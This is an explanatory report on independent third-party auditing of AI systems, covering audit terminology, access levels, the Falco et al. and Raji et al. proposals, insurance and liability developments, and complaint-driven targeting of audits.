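# Independent third-party auditing of AI systems: how it can be designed, what it costs, and the Falco et al. and Raji et al. proposals

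## What a third-party audit of an AI system is

A third-party audit of an AI system checks the system, or the company that makes or runs it, against stated criteria. The auditor is independent of that company, or at least claims to be. The company being audited is called the auditee. The criteria may come from a law, a technical standard, a contract or the company's own public claims. An auditor might test whether hiring software favours men over women, whether a chatbot refuses to help with weapons as its maker promises, or whether a developer protects its models from theft as well as its own policy requires.

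Other industries have long relied on outside checks. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives the American car industry as an example. One federal agency enforces safety rules, another checks the fuel economy figures that manufacturers report, and outside testers examine the claims that manufacturers make to get ahead of competitors. Few laws required audits of AI until recently. New York City's 2021 law on hiring software and the European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act, which covers very large online platforms, were among the first. An industry has grown alongside these laws. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that more than 524 companies in Britain worked in AI assurance, the wider business of checking AI systems and vouching for them, though third-party firms made up a fairly small part of that market.

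Two papers did much to shape the idea. In *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (2021), Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues proposed a way to enforce safety principles for highly automated systems such as self-driving cars. Many such principles had been published, but most were impractical to enforce. Their proposed independent audit would be based on risk assessments, records of operation and adherence to local rules. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues studied audits in finance, environmental protection, health care and other fields to learn how to make outside scrutiny of AI effective. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold AI companies to account, and that much depends on the design of the system around the auditor.

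### Audits, evaluations, impact assessments and certificates

Raji and colleagues define an audit as an evaluation of performance relative to expected behaviour. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it more formally in *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), as a systematic, independent process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far that evidence meets the audit criteria. According to *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that ISO publishes with the International Electrotechnical Commission, the criteria have to exist before the audit starts. Otherwise the auditor would not know what information to collect.

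Suppose a company sells software that reads chest X-rays and advertises that it catches 95 of every 100 tumours. That claim is the criterion. An auditor runs the software on 1,000 scans known to show tumours, and it catches 910. The test results are the evidence, the shortfall of four percentage points is the finding, and the auditor concludes that the claim does not hold. If the company had promised only that its software was "accurate", the auditor could not have judged the claim from the same results.

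*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that operates it. An evaluation doesn't have to compare its result with a standard. Catching 910 tumours out of 1,000 is the result of an evaluation, and it becomes part of an audit when someone compares it with the promised 95 per cent. Most published test scores for AI models are evaluations in this sense.

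An impact assessment is an open-ended study of what a system might do and to whom. Raji and colleagues describe it as less strictly defined than an audit and potentially broader than any one product feature, with room to reflect on the trade-offs behind a release. The company or agency responsible for the system usually carries it out. European data protection law, for instance, requires organisations to describe high-risk uses of personal data, the risks to the people concerned and the planned safeguards before the processing begins. The Canadian government's version, as Cen and Alur describe it, is a questionnaire with 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, classifies bias audits and regulatory inspections as algorithm audits, and risk assessments and impact evaluations as algorithmic impact assessments.

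Certification is a third party's statement, made after the checking, that something meets specified requirements. If the company makes the statement about itself, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. If an authoritative body vouches for the certifier's competence and impartiality, they call that accreditation. An audit can have an unfavorable result and produce no certificate, as the audit of the X-ray software would. A certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee.

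People who write about AI do not keep to these distinctions. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe AI audits as structured evaluations meant to identify risks and improve transparency, which is looser than the ISO wording. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) is stricter, arguing that an external audit has to end in a determination, such as a pass or a fail, so that people outside the company can act on it. Even one of Raji and colleagues' examples of a third-party audit was officially a human rights impact assessment. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, point out that outsiders can hardly verify a company's claim that its product has been audited while the term remains so poorly defined. People need to know the criteria, the auditor and the result to judge such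 a claim.

### First, second and third parties

Audits are conventionally divided into three types by the auditor's relationship to the organization being audited. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. Raji and colleagues put the work of many corporate AI ethics teams in this category. In a second-party audit, a customer, or someone the customer hires, checks that a supplier has kept to the terms of their contract. For example, a public agency might test facial recognition software it has bought to see whether it is biased. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent party is engaged specifically for the audit and usually works to standards set in advance. Examples include the US Food and Drug Administration, when it examines a medical AI tool before the tool goes on sale, and the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility, which Facebook engaged in 2018 to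 assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar.

The word "ostensibly" is important in that definition because a third-party auditor is outside the company but may still be under its influence.

Oversight can also be classed as internal or external. It is internal if the people doing it work for the auditee or have a contract with it, and external if they have neither tie. Regulators, academics, journalists and campaign groups can all provide external oversight. Most external oversight by journalists, academics and non-profits does not conventionally count as auditing, but some of it has been very effective. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested facial recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. The institute did report that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified,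 but only after the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaigning research group, had published its Gender Shades study.

A third-party audit can still count as internal oversight. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit from ORCAA, a consulting company. The audit was third-party because ORCAA is a separate firm that HireVue engaged specifically to do an audit. But ORCAA had a contract with HireVue, which makes the oversight internal under the definition that Raji and colleagues use. A newspaper that tested the same software with made-up applications, and without funding from HireVue, would be providing external oversight.

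Other writers would label ORCAA differently. Cen and Alur call an independent auditor "external" if the company hires it and "third-party" if the company does not, so they would call ORCAA external but not third-party, the reverse of the classification above. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes hired contractors as second parties and reserves "third party" for organisations with no contractual relationship to the developer. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a consultant who acts on a company's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work. The classification of regulators also varies. ISO/IEC list regulators who protect consumers as second parties, while ISO's 2026 guidelines list regulatory authorities as third parties.

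Raji and colleagues sensibly conclude that one should look at how an audit is arranged, since more careful labeling won't resolve this. They warn that a third-party audit may work no differently from a company's audit of itself if the company selects and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may examine, and has to do little about the results.

### What the auditor examines

An auditor can examine a model, a deployed system or a whole company. A model is the trained program, a large set of numbers called weights that turn an input into an output. A deployed system is the model plus everything around it in use, such as standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, and the application through which people use it. An audit of a company also covers its security, its staff and how it decides whether to release a product.

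A good result for one of these does not carry over to the others. A model may fail because it produces dangerous answers, while the system passes because a filter catches them. A company whose product behaves well may still guard its model weights badly. Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole from one such part an "abstraction error". They want auditors of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, to consider software, computing hardware and governance together, partly because a model can do harm even if the company uses it only in-house. They add that an audit of a business building on someone else's frontier model is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited.

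A correct audit conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them.

Audits also differ in how much of the system the auditor can see, and the usual terms for these levels of access come from software testing. An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a system and study the outputs but cannot see its inner workings. Anyone who types a question into a public chatbot has this kind of access. An auditor with grey-box access can also see some of the internals, such as the probabilities that a model gives to possible next words, or samples of its internal logs. An auditor with white-box access can see the full model, including its weights, and can train it further to see how it changes.

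Casper and colleagues add a fourth term, "outside-the-box" access, for information about how a company built and deployed a system, such as source code, training data, documentation, and the results of its own tests. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of "white-box" access, so readers need to check what a report means by the term. An audit of a whole company depends heavily on outside-the-box information, and on interviews and records of board meetings, because questioning a chatbot can't show who in the company has the authority to stop a launch.

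### The central difficulty

An audit is useful to people who cannot look inside the company themselves. They have to rely on the auditor's word, and whether they should depends on how much the auditor saw. The company has reasons to show as little as possible. Its weights, data and methods are what its rivals would most like to have, its records may contain personal information about its users, and every extra person with access adds to the risk of a leak. Cen and Alur raise these concerns about trade secrets, privacy and security, and add that an auditor with a limited budget and limited expertise cannot make good use of unlimited access.

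The UK government reported in its 2025 roadmap that assurance firms have identified a lack of information about the systems they check as a barrier in practice. It found that some companies withhold information because they worry about commercial confidentiality, some put commercial delivery first, and some do not realise what risks their systems pose. Where nobody has set out what an auditor needs, companies may also fear that sharing too much will weaken their security. Confidentiality and security are good reasons to withhold information and a tight release schedule is not, but it can be hard for outsiders to tell which reason is behind a refusal.

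Brundage and colleagues argue that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret. Falco and colleagues present auditing as an alternative to publishing everything. The auditor examines the evidence and gives the public a verdict, which spares the company what they call "excess transparency". This secrecy makes the audit tolerable to the company, but the public has to accept a verdict on evidence it will never see, and the auditor is hard to check.

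Brundage and colleagues ask that auditors get enough access to be confident in their findings, with enough security to reassure the company being audited. In January 2026, they judged that it was not yet feasible to audit a company thoroughly enough to rule out serious deception on its part.

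## The Falco et al. proposal: risk assessments, audit trails and adherence to rules

Falco and colleagues cite a survey of 84 sets of AI principles, of which 73 called for transparency, 68 for justice and fairness, and 60 for avoiding harm. But an engineer does not learn what to build from the principle that a system should be transparent, and no single authority could check every organisation that claims to follow it. Falco and colleagues wanted rules concrete enough for independent auditors to check.

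Falco et al. called their scheme the Independent Audit of AI Systems, or IAAIS, pronounced "eyes". It is meant for systems that analyse data, reach a decision by algorithm and act on it automatically, in fields such as transport, health care and financial trading, where a failure can kill or ruin people. Each industry would decide which of its systems need an audit. The paper's 20 authors included a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, an author from the reinsurer Swiss Re, and the executive director of ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria, so the proposal borrows a good deal from aviation, insurance and accounting.

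### Assessing the risks before deployment

Before releasing a system, the developer lists the ways it could hurt people and says how it will deal with each. Existing safety standards rank harms by likelihood and severity, which helps a developer decide how much human supervision the system needs. BS 8611, a British standard for robots, starts from 20 ethical hazards and advises on reducing each one. Developers can overlook risks to people unlike themselves, so the assessment must consider everyone who might use the system or be affected by it. Falco and colleagues also want feedback from those people, which they admit was not existing practice.

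Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a well-understood feature is safe. But nobody can list every situation that a self-driving car will meet, so its developer has to rely on other methods, such as stress tests. If the system keeps learning, the developer also has to check whether the assumptions behind the risk assessment still hold.

Falco and colleagues say the field needs something like a building code, a set of minimum specifications that every system must meet. Researchers had proposed such codes for ordinary software and for medical devices. Nobody had yet written one for highly automated systems, and they leave that to future research.

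### A flight recorder for AI

Falco and colleagues want automated systems to keep an audit trail, equivalent to the flight data recorders on airliners. It would record what the system did and in what circumstances, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure and work out who was responsible. The contents would vary by industry. A medical device would log every keypress with the time and its sensor readings. Financial trading systems already record each trade, but might also need to record how software contributed to the decision.

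Investigators can explain little about an accident from a recorder alone, so they also interview witnesses and collect forensic evidence to work out what happened and how to prevent it from happening again. The paper reports that investigators of accidents with social robots had neither a standard recorder nor a standard procedure.

The recorder would also capture near-misses, in which something goes wrong but nobody is hurt. Falco and colleagues cite good evidence that reporting near-misses and acting on them makes an industry safer. In American aviation, disclosure of individual incidents is voluntary, and the public sees only the analysis of combined data that a safety committee approves. Falco and colleagues want to go further. Under IAAIS, companies would have to put anonymised incident data in a public repository, where independent researchers could look for patterns across manufacturers.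 Anonymising the data may be difficult, because a detailed record of how a car misread a junction could reveal whose car it was.

### Local rules and sector boards

The third principle, adherence, means that a system follows the rules of the place and industry it works in. For example, a robot in an assisted-living home has to meet both its city's privacy requirements and the rules of the health care sector. Falco and colleagues propose a national oversight board for each sector, which would rule on doubtful cases found in audits. Local chapters could add their own requirements. They accept that this creates many regulators, all of which need resources, but they expect smaller bodies to be more agile than a single large one like the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

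Falco et al. also mention the more aggressive option of building a jurisdiction's rules into the local network that the systems connect to, so that compliance is compulsory. Such a network would have to keep working under cyberattack.

### What the public sees and who enforces the audit

Experts and interested parties would together turn laws, guidelines and good practice into binary audit rules, each of which the auditor can mark only as "compliant" or "non-compliant". Companies would disclose the known risks of their systems and the steps taken to reduce them. The auditor would keep the rest, including intellectual property, confidential.

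Falco and colleagues write that society gets a "liability shield" from the auditor in exchange for this protection from "excess transparency". They do not explain the phrase, but it presumably means that the auditor is answerable for a wrong verdict. Elsewhere they say that auditors were not legally liable at the time for misrepresenting a system's safety. The public would therefore have to wait for a change in the law to get this shield, while companies would be protected immediately.

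The paper names insurers, courts and government agencies as possible enforcers. An insurer has to estimate how likely an accident is, what it would cost and who would be at fault. It could refuse to cover a system that lacks a risk assessment and continuous logs. Because most companies rely on insurance, audits could then spread without any new law. After an accident, courts decide whether a company took the care that the law expects, and they could come to treat an independent audit as part of that care. Falco and colleagues also suggest compensating victims without proof of fault, as workers' compensation does, so that companies have less reason to hide their mistakes.

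Falco et al. prefer that governments begin with incentives while regulators are still learning about the risks. They suggest tax benefits, or conditions on subsidies like those the United States attached to its 2009 funding for electronic health records. Regulators that can already fine or shut down companies could later require audits in their own industries.

### One self-driving car through the scheme

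Suppose a company wants to run self-driving taxis in Nevada. Its engineers list the hazards, one of which is that the sensors fail to recognise a pedestrian. This is unlikely but deadly, so the company decides to keep a human driver in the front seat after dark. An auditor then checks the taxi against rules from a national vehicle board and its Nevada chapter. The auditor confirms that the company assessed this hazard, that the driver is there, and that the recorder stores sensor readings and braking commands with the time of each, so the taxi passes.

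Some months later the taxi gets a flat tyre, and the garage that repairs it knocks the sensors slightly out of line. The next day the car brakes late for a cyclist and narrowly misses hitting them. The recorder stores the event and the company files a near-miss report, but nobody connects it with the repair. A week later, in daylight and with the front seat empty, the car kills a pedestrian. Investigators compare the recorder's data with witness statements and the condition of the car, and trace the fault to the garage.

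The insurer now has to work out who pays. Falco et al., whose own example is a flat tyre, want a "chain of custody" in which everyone who works on the car is insured and accredited to do so. An accredited garage would have its own insurer to share the cost. If the taxi company had used an unaccredited garage, it would find it harder to pass on the blame. The pedestrian's family could also sue. A court might decide, as in another of the paper's examples, that reasonable care requires a "guardian driver" in the front seat. The company would then be liable for having used one only at night, and its risk assessment would hurt its defence because it proves that the company knew about the hazard.

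The auditor in this story made no mistake, since the audit described the car as it was before the repair. Somebody could have prevented the death by reading the near-miss report in time, but that requires staff all year round, which is more than the auditor's visit needed for a certificate.

### Whether yes-or-no rules suit AI

ForHumanity has done the most to turn the proposal into working rules. It was founded in 2016 and first wrote about independent audits of AI systems in 2017, before the Falco et al. paper. Its page *Independent Audit of AI Systems* argues that ambiguous criteria make auditors cautious, so they presume non-compliance. Its scheme does not certify partial compliance.

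Binary rules work well for checking whether a car records every braking command, but badly for checking whether it recognises pedestrians well enough, unless somebody has decided how well is enough. Falco and colleagues said this sort of specification was missing. Without it, a rule-writer can still ask whether the company chose a threshold and wrote down its reasons, but the yes-or-no answer only describes the company's paperwork.

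The criteria described in ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) often take this route. They come in three strengths:

- A "shall" criterion is a requirement, and a company that does not meet it fails.
- A "should" criterion is a recommendation. The company can follow it, or document that it has accepted the risk of not following it and why.
- A "may" criterion is a free choice, which the company satisfies by documenting what it chose, with the pros and cons.

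The taxi company could therefore ignore a recommendation about night driving, explain its decision in writing and still be fully compliant. The manual lists six kinds of evidence: contracts, correspondence, internal records, procedure manuals, public documents and physical testing. An auditor can satisfy even the last of these by examining records of past events. A written acceptance of risk would be useful in court as a record of exactly what the company knew and who approved the risk, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the car is safe.

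The manual also reintroduces grades by allowing an auditor to record whether compliance is merely "sufficient" or "mature", if the contract provides for it. Brundage and colleagues instead use their AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit deserves. Adding such a confidence grade to a pass-or-fail verdict could be useful, since a pass based on documents alone is weaker than one based on tests.

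Fixed rules also go out of date. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) warns that regulation can become a static barrier, and proposes a standing board to keep audit standards current. ForHumanity revises its criteria, and a certified company has until its next annual audit to meet the new ones. Significant changes to a system require a new certificate, but someone has to decide which changes are significant.

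ForHumanity counted more than 1,500 contributors in its 2023 manual and more than 3,200 in its *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026). In January 2026 it released draft material for audits of hiring tools in the European Union, the *EU Automated Employment Decision Tool Use Case List 2026*. It has also submitted a certification scheme for data protection law to the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), but its *UK GDPR* page still listed the status as "in progress" in July 2026. The ICO's register of approved schemes did not include it.

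### The comparison with accounting

Falco and colleagues model their proposal on financial auditing. In their account, Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP), the common rules for American company accounts, were put in place in 1973, and the SEC made listed companies adopt them in less than 18 months. They write that the resulting "infrastructure of trust" is so robust that people trust audited accounts except in cases of malfeasance and fraud such as Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

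According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards*, the term "generally accepted accounting principles" (GAAP) became common in the late 1930s. In 1938 the SEC announced that it would presume accounts to be misleading if they used practices without "substantial authoritative support". Zeff (2021), in *Evolution of U.S. Regulation and the Standard-Setting Process for Financial Reporting*, counts three successive private bodies that set the standards. The first worked from 1939 to 1959 and the second from 1959 to 1973, when the current one, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, took over.

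The SEC recognised the new board in its *Statement of Policy on the Establishment and Improvement of Accounting Principles* (1973), which gave the board's standards the authoritative support that the 1938 policy required and kept the older bodies' rules in force until the board replaced them. ForHumanity's manual gives yet another date for the SEC's mandate, 1975.

The date matters because audits came well before common accounting rules, while the short version makes it look as if a regulator can create trusted audits in a year and a half. Zeff's timeline *Evolution of US Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP) 1929-2004* describes how the New York Stock Exchange had persuaded most of its listed companies to have their accounts audited by the end of the 1920s, though the contents of those accounts still varied greatly between companies. AI auditing today looks more like financial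 auditing in the 1920s than in 1973. This is mildly encouraging for IAAIS, since auditors can start before the rules are settled, but the accounting rules took decades to develop, with a federal regulator backing them for most of that time.

Accounting is not purely binary either. The SEC's 1973 statement cites a rule in the accountants' code of conduct that required them to depart from a standard if, in unusual circumstances, following it would make the accounts misleading. An AI auditor who can only choose between "compliant" and "non-compliant" would need a similar way to report that a system meets every rule but is still dangerous.

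The exception for fraud is also large, because fraud is one of the things people hope an auditor will catch. Counting uneventful audits does not show how good auditors are, since an audit can be uneventful because the accounts were sound or because the auditor missed something. A defence of ForHumanity's scheme in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, nevertheless treats Enron as an extreme outlier beside the "99.99%" of audits that pass without fanfare.

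### Reputation and licences

An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to judge it leniently. Falco and colleagues call this the principal-agent problem and offer two remedies. The first is reputation, since an auditor who passes a system that later fails in public will lose credibility. The second is a possible future licence, which a professional society or government body could take away for misconduct. Falco and colleagues hope the penalties would outweigh anything an auditor could gain from a false report, and say this is already largely true of financial auditors.

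Reputation is the weaker of the two because it works only if the failure becomes public and people trace it back to the audit. A fatal crash might meet both conditions, but it may come years after the audit or never, while the auditor is paid every year. In the taxi case, the auditor could also truthfully say that the car was fine on the day of the audit. A licence can work before any accident happens, as long as somebody regularly re-examines the auditor's work.

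ForHumanity's rules are stricter than the paper's. An auditor may accept only reasonable audit fees from a client, may not advise a company and audit it within the same 12 months, and is liable for falsely declaring a system compliant. Auditors must pass ForHumanity's exams, and ForHumanity can inspect their reports and working papers. ISO (2025) has since published requirements for bodies that certify how organisations manage AI, which is another step towards a licensed profession.

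However, the company under audit still pays the auditor and defines in their contract which system the audit covers. The manual forbids a misleading definition, but a taxi company could presumably have its booking software certified and leave its driving software for another year. ForHumanity, which inspects the auditors, has an interest in there being many audits because it depends partly on licence fees, which auditors owe when they receive revenue from the work. Evidence from other industries gives some reason to worry about auditors being paid by their clients.

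### What insurers and courts have done since

Falco and colleagues hoped that insurers would demand audits, but by 2026 many insurers were preparing to exclude AI from their policies instead. Ordinary business policies had mostly covered losses from AI by default, because nothing in them excluded it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" such systems.

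In 2025, the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the exclusion extends to a customer's own AI policies and procedures. An insurer that excludes AI altogether has no reason to ask for an audit, and a company gets no better terms for being careful.

It isn't clear how far the exclusions have spread. In July 2026 one of the people who wrote the standard forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that in September most insurers' policies still did not address AI and the market had no clear standard. Because the exclusions concern general business insurance, they are only indirect evidence about fleets of self-driving cars.

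Lyons says insurers are cautious because they have few past losses from which to calculate a price, and because one fault in an AI system can produce thousands of claims at once, for example when a factory's inspection system passes an entire run of defective goods. An audit would show an insurer which precautions a company takes, but not how often companies with those precautions have accidents. The public repository of accidents and near-misses would help more in estimating that rate, so it is one of the most useful parts of the proposal for insurers.

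One company has built something close to what Falco and colleagues described. Fortune (2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 with $15 million in funding to provide insurance, audits and certification for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to Insurance Journal (2025), AIUC tests agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and the results determine whether an agent can be insured and at what price. Insurtech Insights reports in *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, has obtained insurance this way.

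AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance, although separate accredited auditors collect evidence and write the reports. Zeltser relays the criticism that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step, and compares it to that of the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if agents they had certified went wrong. This is a better incentive than reputation alone, though its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears.

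Courts have had more AI cases to decide, but few of the kind imagined in the paper. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher, cited by Carrier Management, found that AI-related lawsuits in the United States increased by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025. Most AI litigation so far has been about intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and statements to investors. As of July 2026, there was no leading case on how to interpret the new insurance exclusions.

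## The Raji et al. proposal: five choices in designing an audit system

Falco and colleagues give only a few sentences to the danger that an auditor will go easy on a client, but Raji and colleagues make the auditor's position their main subject. They argue that lawmakers had started to call for AI audits without asking how audits work in other industries, and that most of the proposed audits left the company in control.

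### Outsiders found the failures, but the laws relied on insiders

By 2022, people with no ties to the companies involved had uncovered many of the worst known failures of AI systems, in fields such as hiring, tenant screening, criminal justice and public health. Their work led to lawsuits, congressional hearings and the withdrawal or redesign of some systems. Repeated audits revealed that Facebook was still discriminating against minority users in job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop.

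Laws and bills at the time focused on audits that companies would commission, pay for and control. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill before the US Congress in 2022, listed in detail what a company's own impact assessment had to contain. Raji and colleagues object that internal auditors work from the company's legal duties and its own principles, so they can overlook people who are neither customers nor regulators. A company that makes policing software, for example, tends to focus more on the police who use it than on the neighbourhoods they patrol. Companies may also silence employees whose findings are unwelcome. According to the paper, Google dismissed researchers on an internal AI team and blocked their criticism of large language models, which later proved essential to its product plans.

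Government auditors had shortcomings too. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) largely relied on companies' own tests when it assessed medical devices that use AI. When lawmakers provided for outside scrutiny, they allowed few people to carry it out. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, gave outside access only to academic researchers.

### Thirteen audit systems compared

Raji and colleagues surveyed 13 audit systems, nearly all American, in fields from organic food to company accounts. Two are self-audits, one is a customer's audit of its suppliers, and ten are third-party audits. The survey compares them on five design choices:

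- Target and scope: whom to audit, and against what. Nearly all the systems have specific standards. Five of the ten third-party systems cover everyone subject to the rules, while the others select targets at random, by risk or in response to complaints.
- Independence: who selects and pays the auditor, and whether auditors have to rotate. In six of the ten, the auditee chooses and pays a private auditor. Public agencies do the work in the other four. Only two require rotation.
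- Auditor privileges: what auditors may see, and what protects them from retaliation. Every system gives them some confidential information, such as patient records or a look inside a factory.
- Professional standards: who may be an auditor, and how auditors should work. All six systems in which the auditee pays require accreditation.
- Action after the audit: what the auditor, the auditee and others have to do about the results. Auditors can recommend changes in nine of the ten third-party systems, but the survey records a duty to publish the audit's contents in only three.

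A company can pay its auditor without controlling the audit. An American toymaker, for example, chooses and pays the laboratory that tests its toys. But federal law requires a test of every toy meant for children aged 12 or under, safety rules determine what the laboratory tests for, and the laboratory must be accredited. The toymaker therefore cannot skip the test or replace it with an easier one.

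### When a third-party audit works like a self-audit

Many AI audits lack these constraints, which is why Raji and colleagues warn that a third-party audit under the company's control "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit". A company that controls the choice of auditor, the scope, the access and the results has several chances to keep bad news from coming out.

Suppose a company sells ten hiring tests and suspects that two of them are unfair to older applicants. It can look for a lenient auditor, offer one of the other eight tests, and hand over documents instead of the software. If the auditor finds a problem anyway, the company can keep the report private. Even an honest auditor might report that everything examined was in order. The public would learn no more from that report than from one written by the company's own staff, and would still know nothing about the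 two suspect tests.

ORCAA's audit of HireVue, the hiring software company, had several of these weaknesses. It covered the documentation for just one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. HireVue managed the publicity, and anyone who wanted to see the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

The warning is an argument about incentives, and nobody has tested it by comparing such audits with self-audits. It applies to a company that pays the auditor, chooses the questions and can hide the answers. A company that only pays the auditor has much less control over the result.

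### Choosing whom to audit

Auditing everyone is the simplest rule, and it prevents the worst companies from opting out. But it takes many auditors, so it is easier for toys, which a laboratory can check with standard tests, than for large AI systems. If auditors are scarce, a regulator can send them where the risk seems greatest or where people have complained. The FDA does both for medicines already on sale. Patients, carers and health workers report suspected side effects to a database, and FDA staff review the reports. They may then conduct further studies, change a medicine's label or reconsider its approval.

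To select by risk, a regulator needs to know which systems exist and what could go wrong with them. This is very hard to find out for AI, since companies rarely disclose their use of algorithms. Complaints can help because they come from people who have already seen the harm.

American nursing homes are a good place to check whether complaints point to real problems, because inspectors visit them routinely and also investigate complaints. *Nursing home complaints and quality of care* (Stevenson, 2006) found, using national data from 1998 to 2002, that homes with worse complaint records tended to have fewer nurses and aides, and that inspectors tended to find more violations there on later visits.

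Complaints can also reveal problems that routine inspections miss. Peterson and Bowblis (2023), in *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores, Recertification Survey Scores*, calculated two star ratings for each of 15,499 homes, one from routine inspections and one from complaint investigations. The ratings differed for 69.1 per cent of the homes, and most homes with the lowest complaint rating did better in routine inspections. Relatives and staff can complain at any time, while routine inspections take place every 9 to 15 months, and critics say they are predictable enough for a home to prepare.

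A home that gets no complaints is harder to interpret. In the same data, complaint investigations had found no violations at about a quarter of the homes. Peterson and Bowblis point out that the residents may be content, but they may also not know how to complain, or fear retaliation. In *Failing to Complain*, Bhattacharyya, Peterson and colleagues (2021) found that the tenth of homes with the highest share of residents with dementia had fewer substantiated complaints than average homes, although they also had lower staffing hours. Good care could explain this, but so could residents being unable to complain. If an algorithm turns someone down for a flat and they never learn that an algorithm was involved, they are just as unlikely to complain about it.

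### Correcting for people who complain less

Some groups complain less than others about the same problem. Kontokosta and Hong (2021), in *Bias in smart city governance*, compared residents' complaints in Kansas City, Missouri, with the city's own condition scores for 29,884 sections of street. Residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods had worse streets and were less satisfied with city services, but they were less likely to report street problems and tended to save their complaints for more serious matters. A city that repaired streets in response to complaints would therefore neglect some of the streets that most needed repair.

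Raji and colleagues cite evidence of similar bias in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but also an earlier analysis in which minority neighbourhoods seemed, if anything, to complain more. Because the pattern varies, a regulator would have to measure the bias in its own data before correcting for it.

This is difficult because a quiet neighbourhood may have few problems or few people who report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to distinguish the two by using duplicate reports. The first report of a fallen tree establishes that the problem exists. Further reports, up to the time the city inspects the tree, show how readily people in that area report things. If reports arrive at random but at a steady average rate, that rate can be estimated as:

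reporting rate = number of repeat reports ÷ total days between first report and inspection

The average delay before anyone reports a problem is then one divided by this rate. Suppose residents in each of two districts report 100 fallen trees, and the city takes ten days to inspect each one. That gives 1,000 days of observation per district. If the first district sends 300 repeat reports, its rate is 0.3 a day and the average delay before a first report is a little over three days. If the second district sends 100, its rate is 0.1 a day and the average delay is ten days. The city could allow for this difference by giving more weight to a single report from the second district.

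Liu and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 reports in New York and 900,000 in Chicago, and found that some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as quickly as others. In New York, reporting was faster in areas that were richer, whiter and more densely populated, and in those with more graduates. The city's parks department has used the estimates in its decisions.

The method would be harder to use for AI. Many people can see the same fallen tree, but a rejected tenant usually sees only their own rejection. Somebody would have to work out which rejections came from the same fault. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of counting as an unsolved problem, since a recurring failure could count as one incident or many.

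Complaints also take up inspectors' time. Applebaum, Bowblis and colleagues (2024), in *Nursing Facility Responses to Growing Consumer Complaints*, report that complaints about nursing homes in Ohio rose by 40 per cent between 2016 and 2021, greatly straining the inspection system. In one recent year, inspectors completed fewer than 40 per cent of the state's routine inspections on time. If complaints crowd out routine visits, the people who suffer most may be those who don't complain. An AI regulator would be wise to reserve some audits for systems that nobody has complained about.

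### A national incident reporting system

Raji and colleagues propose a national system through which people outside a company could report harm from its algorithms. The company would no longer decide whether an audit takes place. Instead, regulators would prioritize audits of products that attract repeated complaints. They could invite auditors to bid for the work or offer rewards for finding faults, and then base penalties on the results.

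Raji had presented an earlier version of the proposal at a Stanford conference. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, could play a key role because it already had an incident database, a way of vetting auditors and the legal power to enforce the rules.

People can report an algorithm only if they know it was used on them, so Raji and colleagues want public disclosure of the algorithmic products in use. Companies could also invite complaints, as "How am I driving?" stickers on lorries do, though too many notices can have the opposite effect. European privacy rules produced so many pop-ups that users tired of them, with no meaningful gain in privacy. The reporting system would also have to seek out complaints from minority groups, because even people who know something is wrong often lack the vocabulary to describe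 it or the evidence to prove it.

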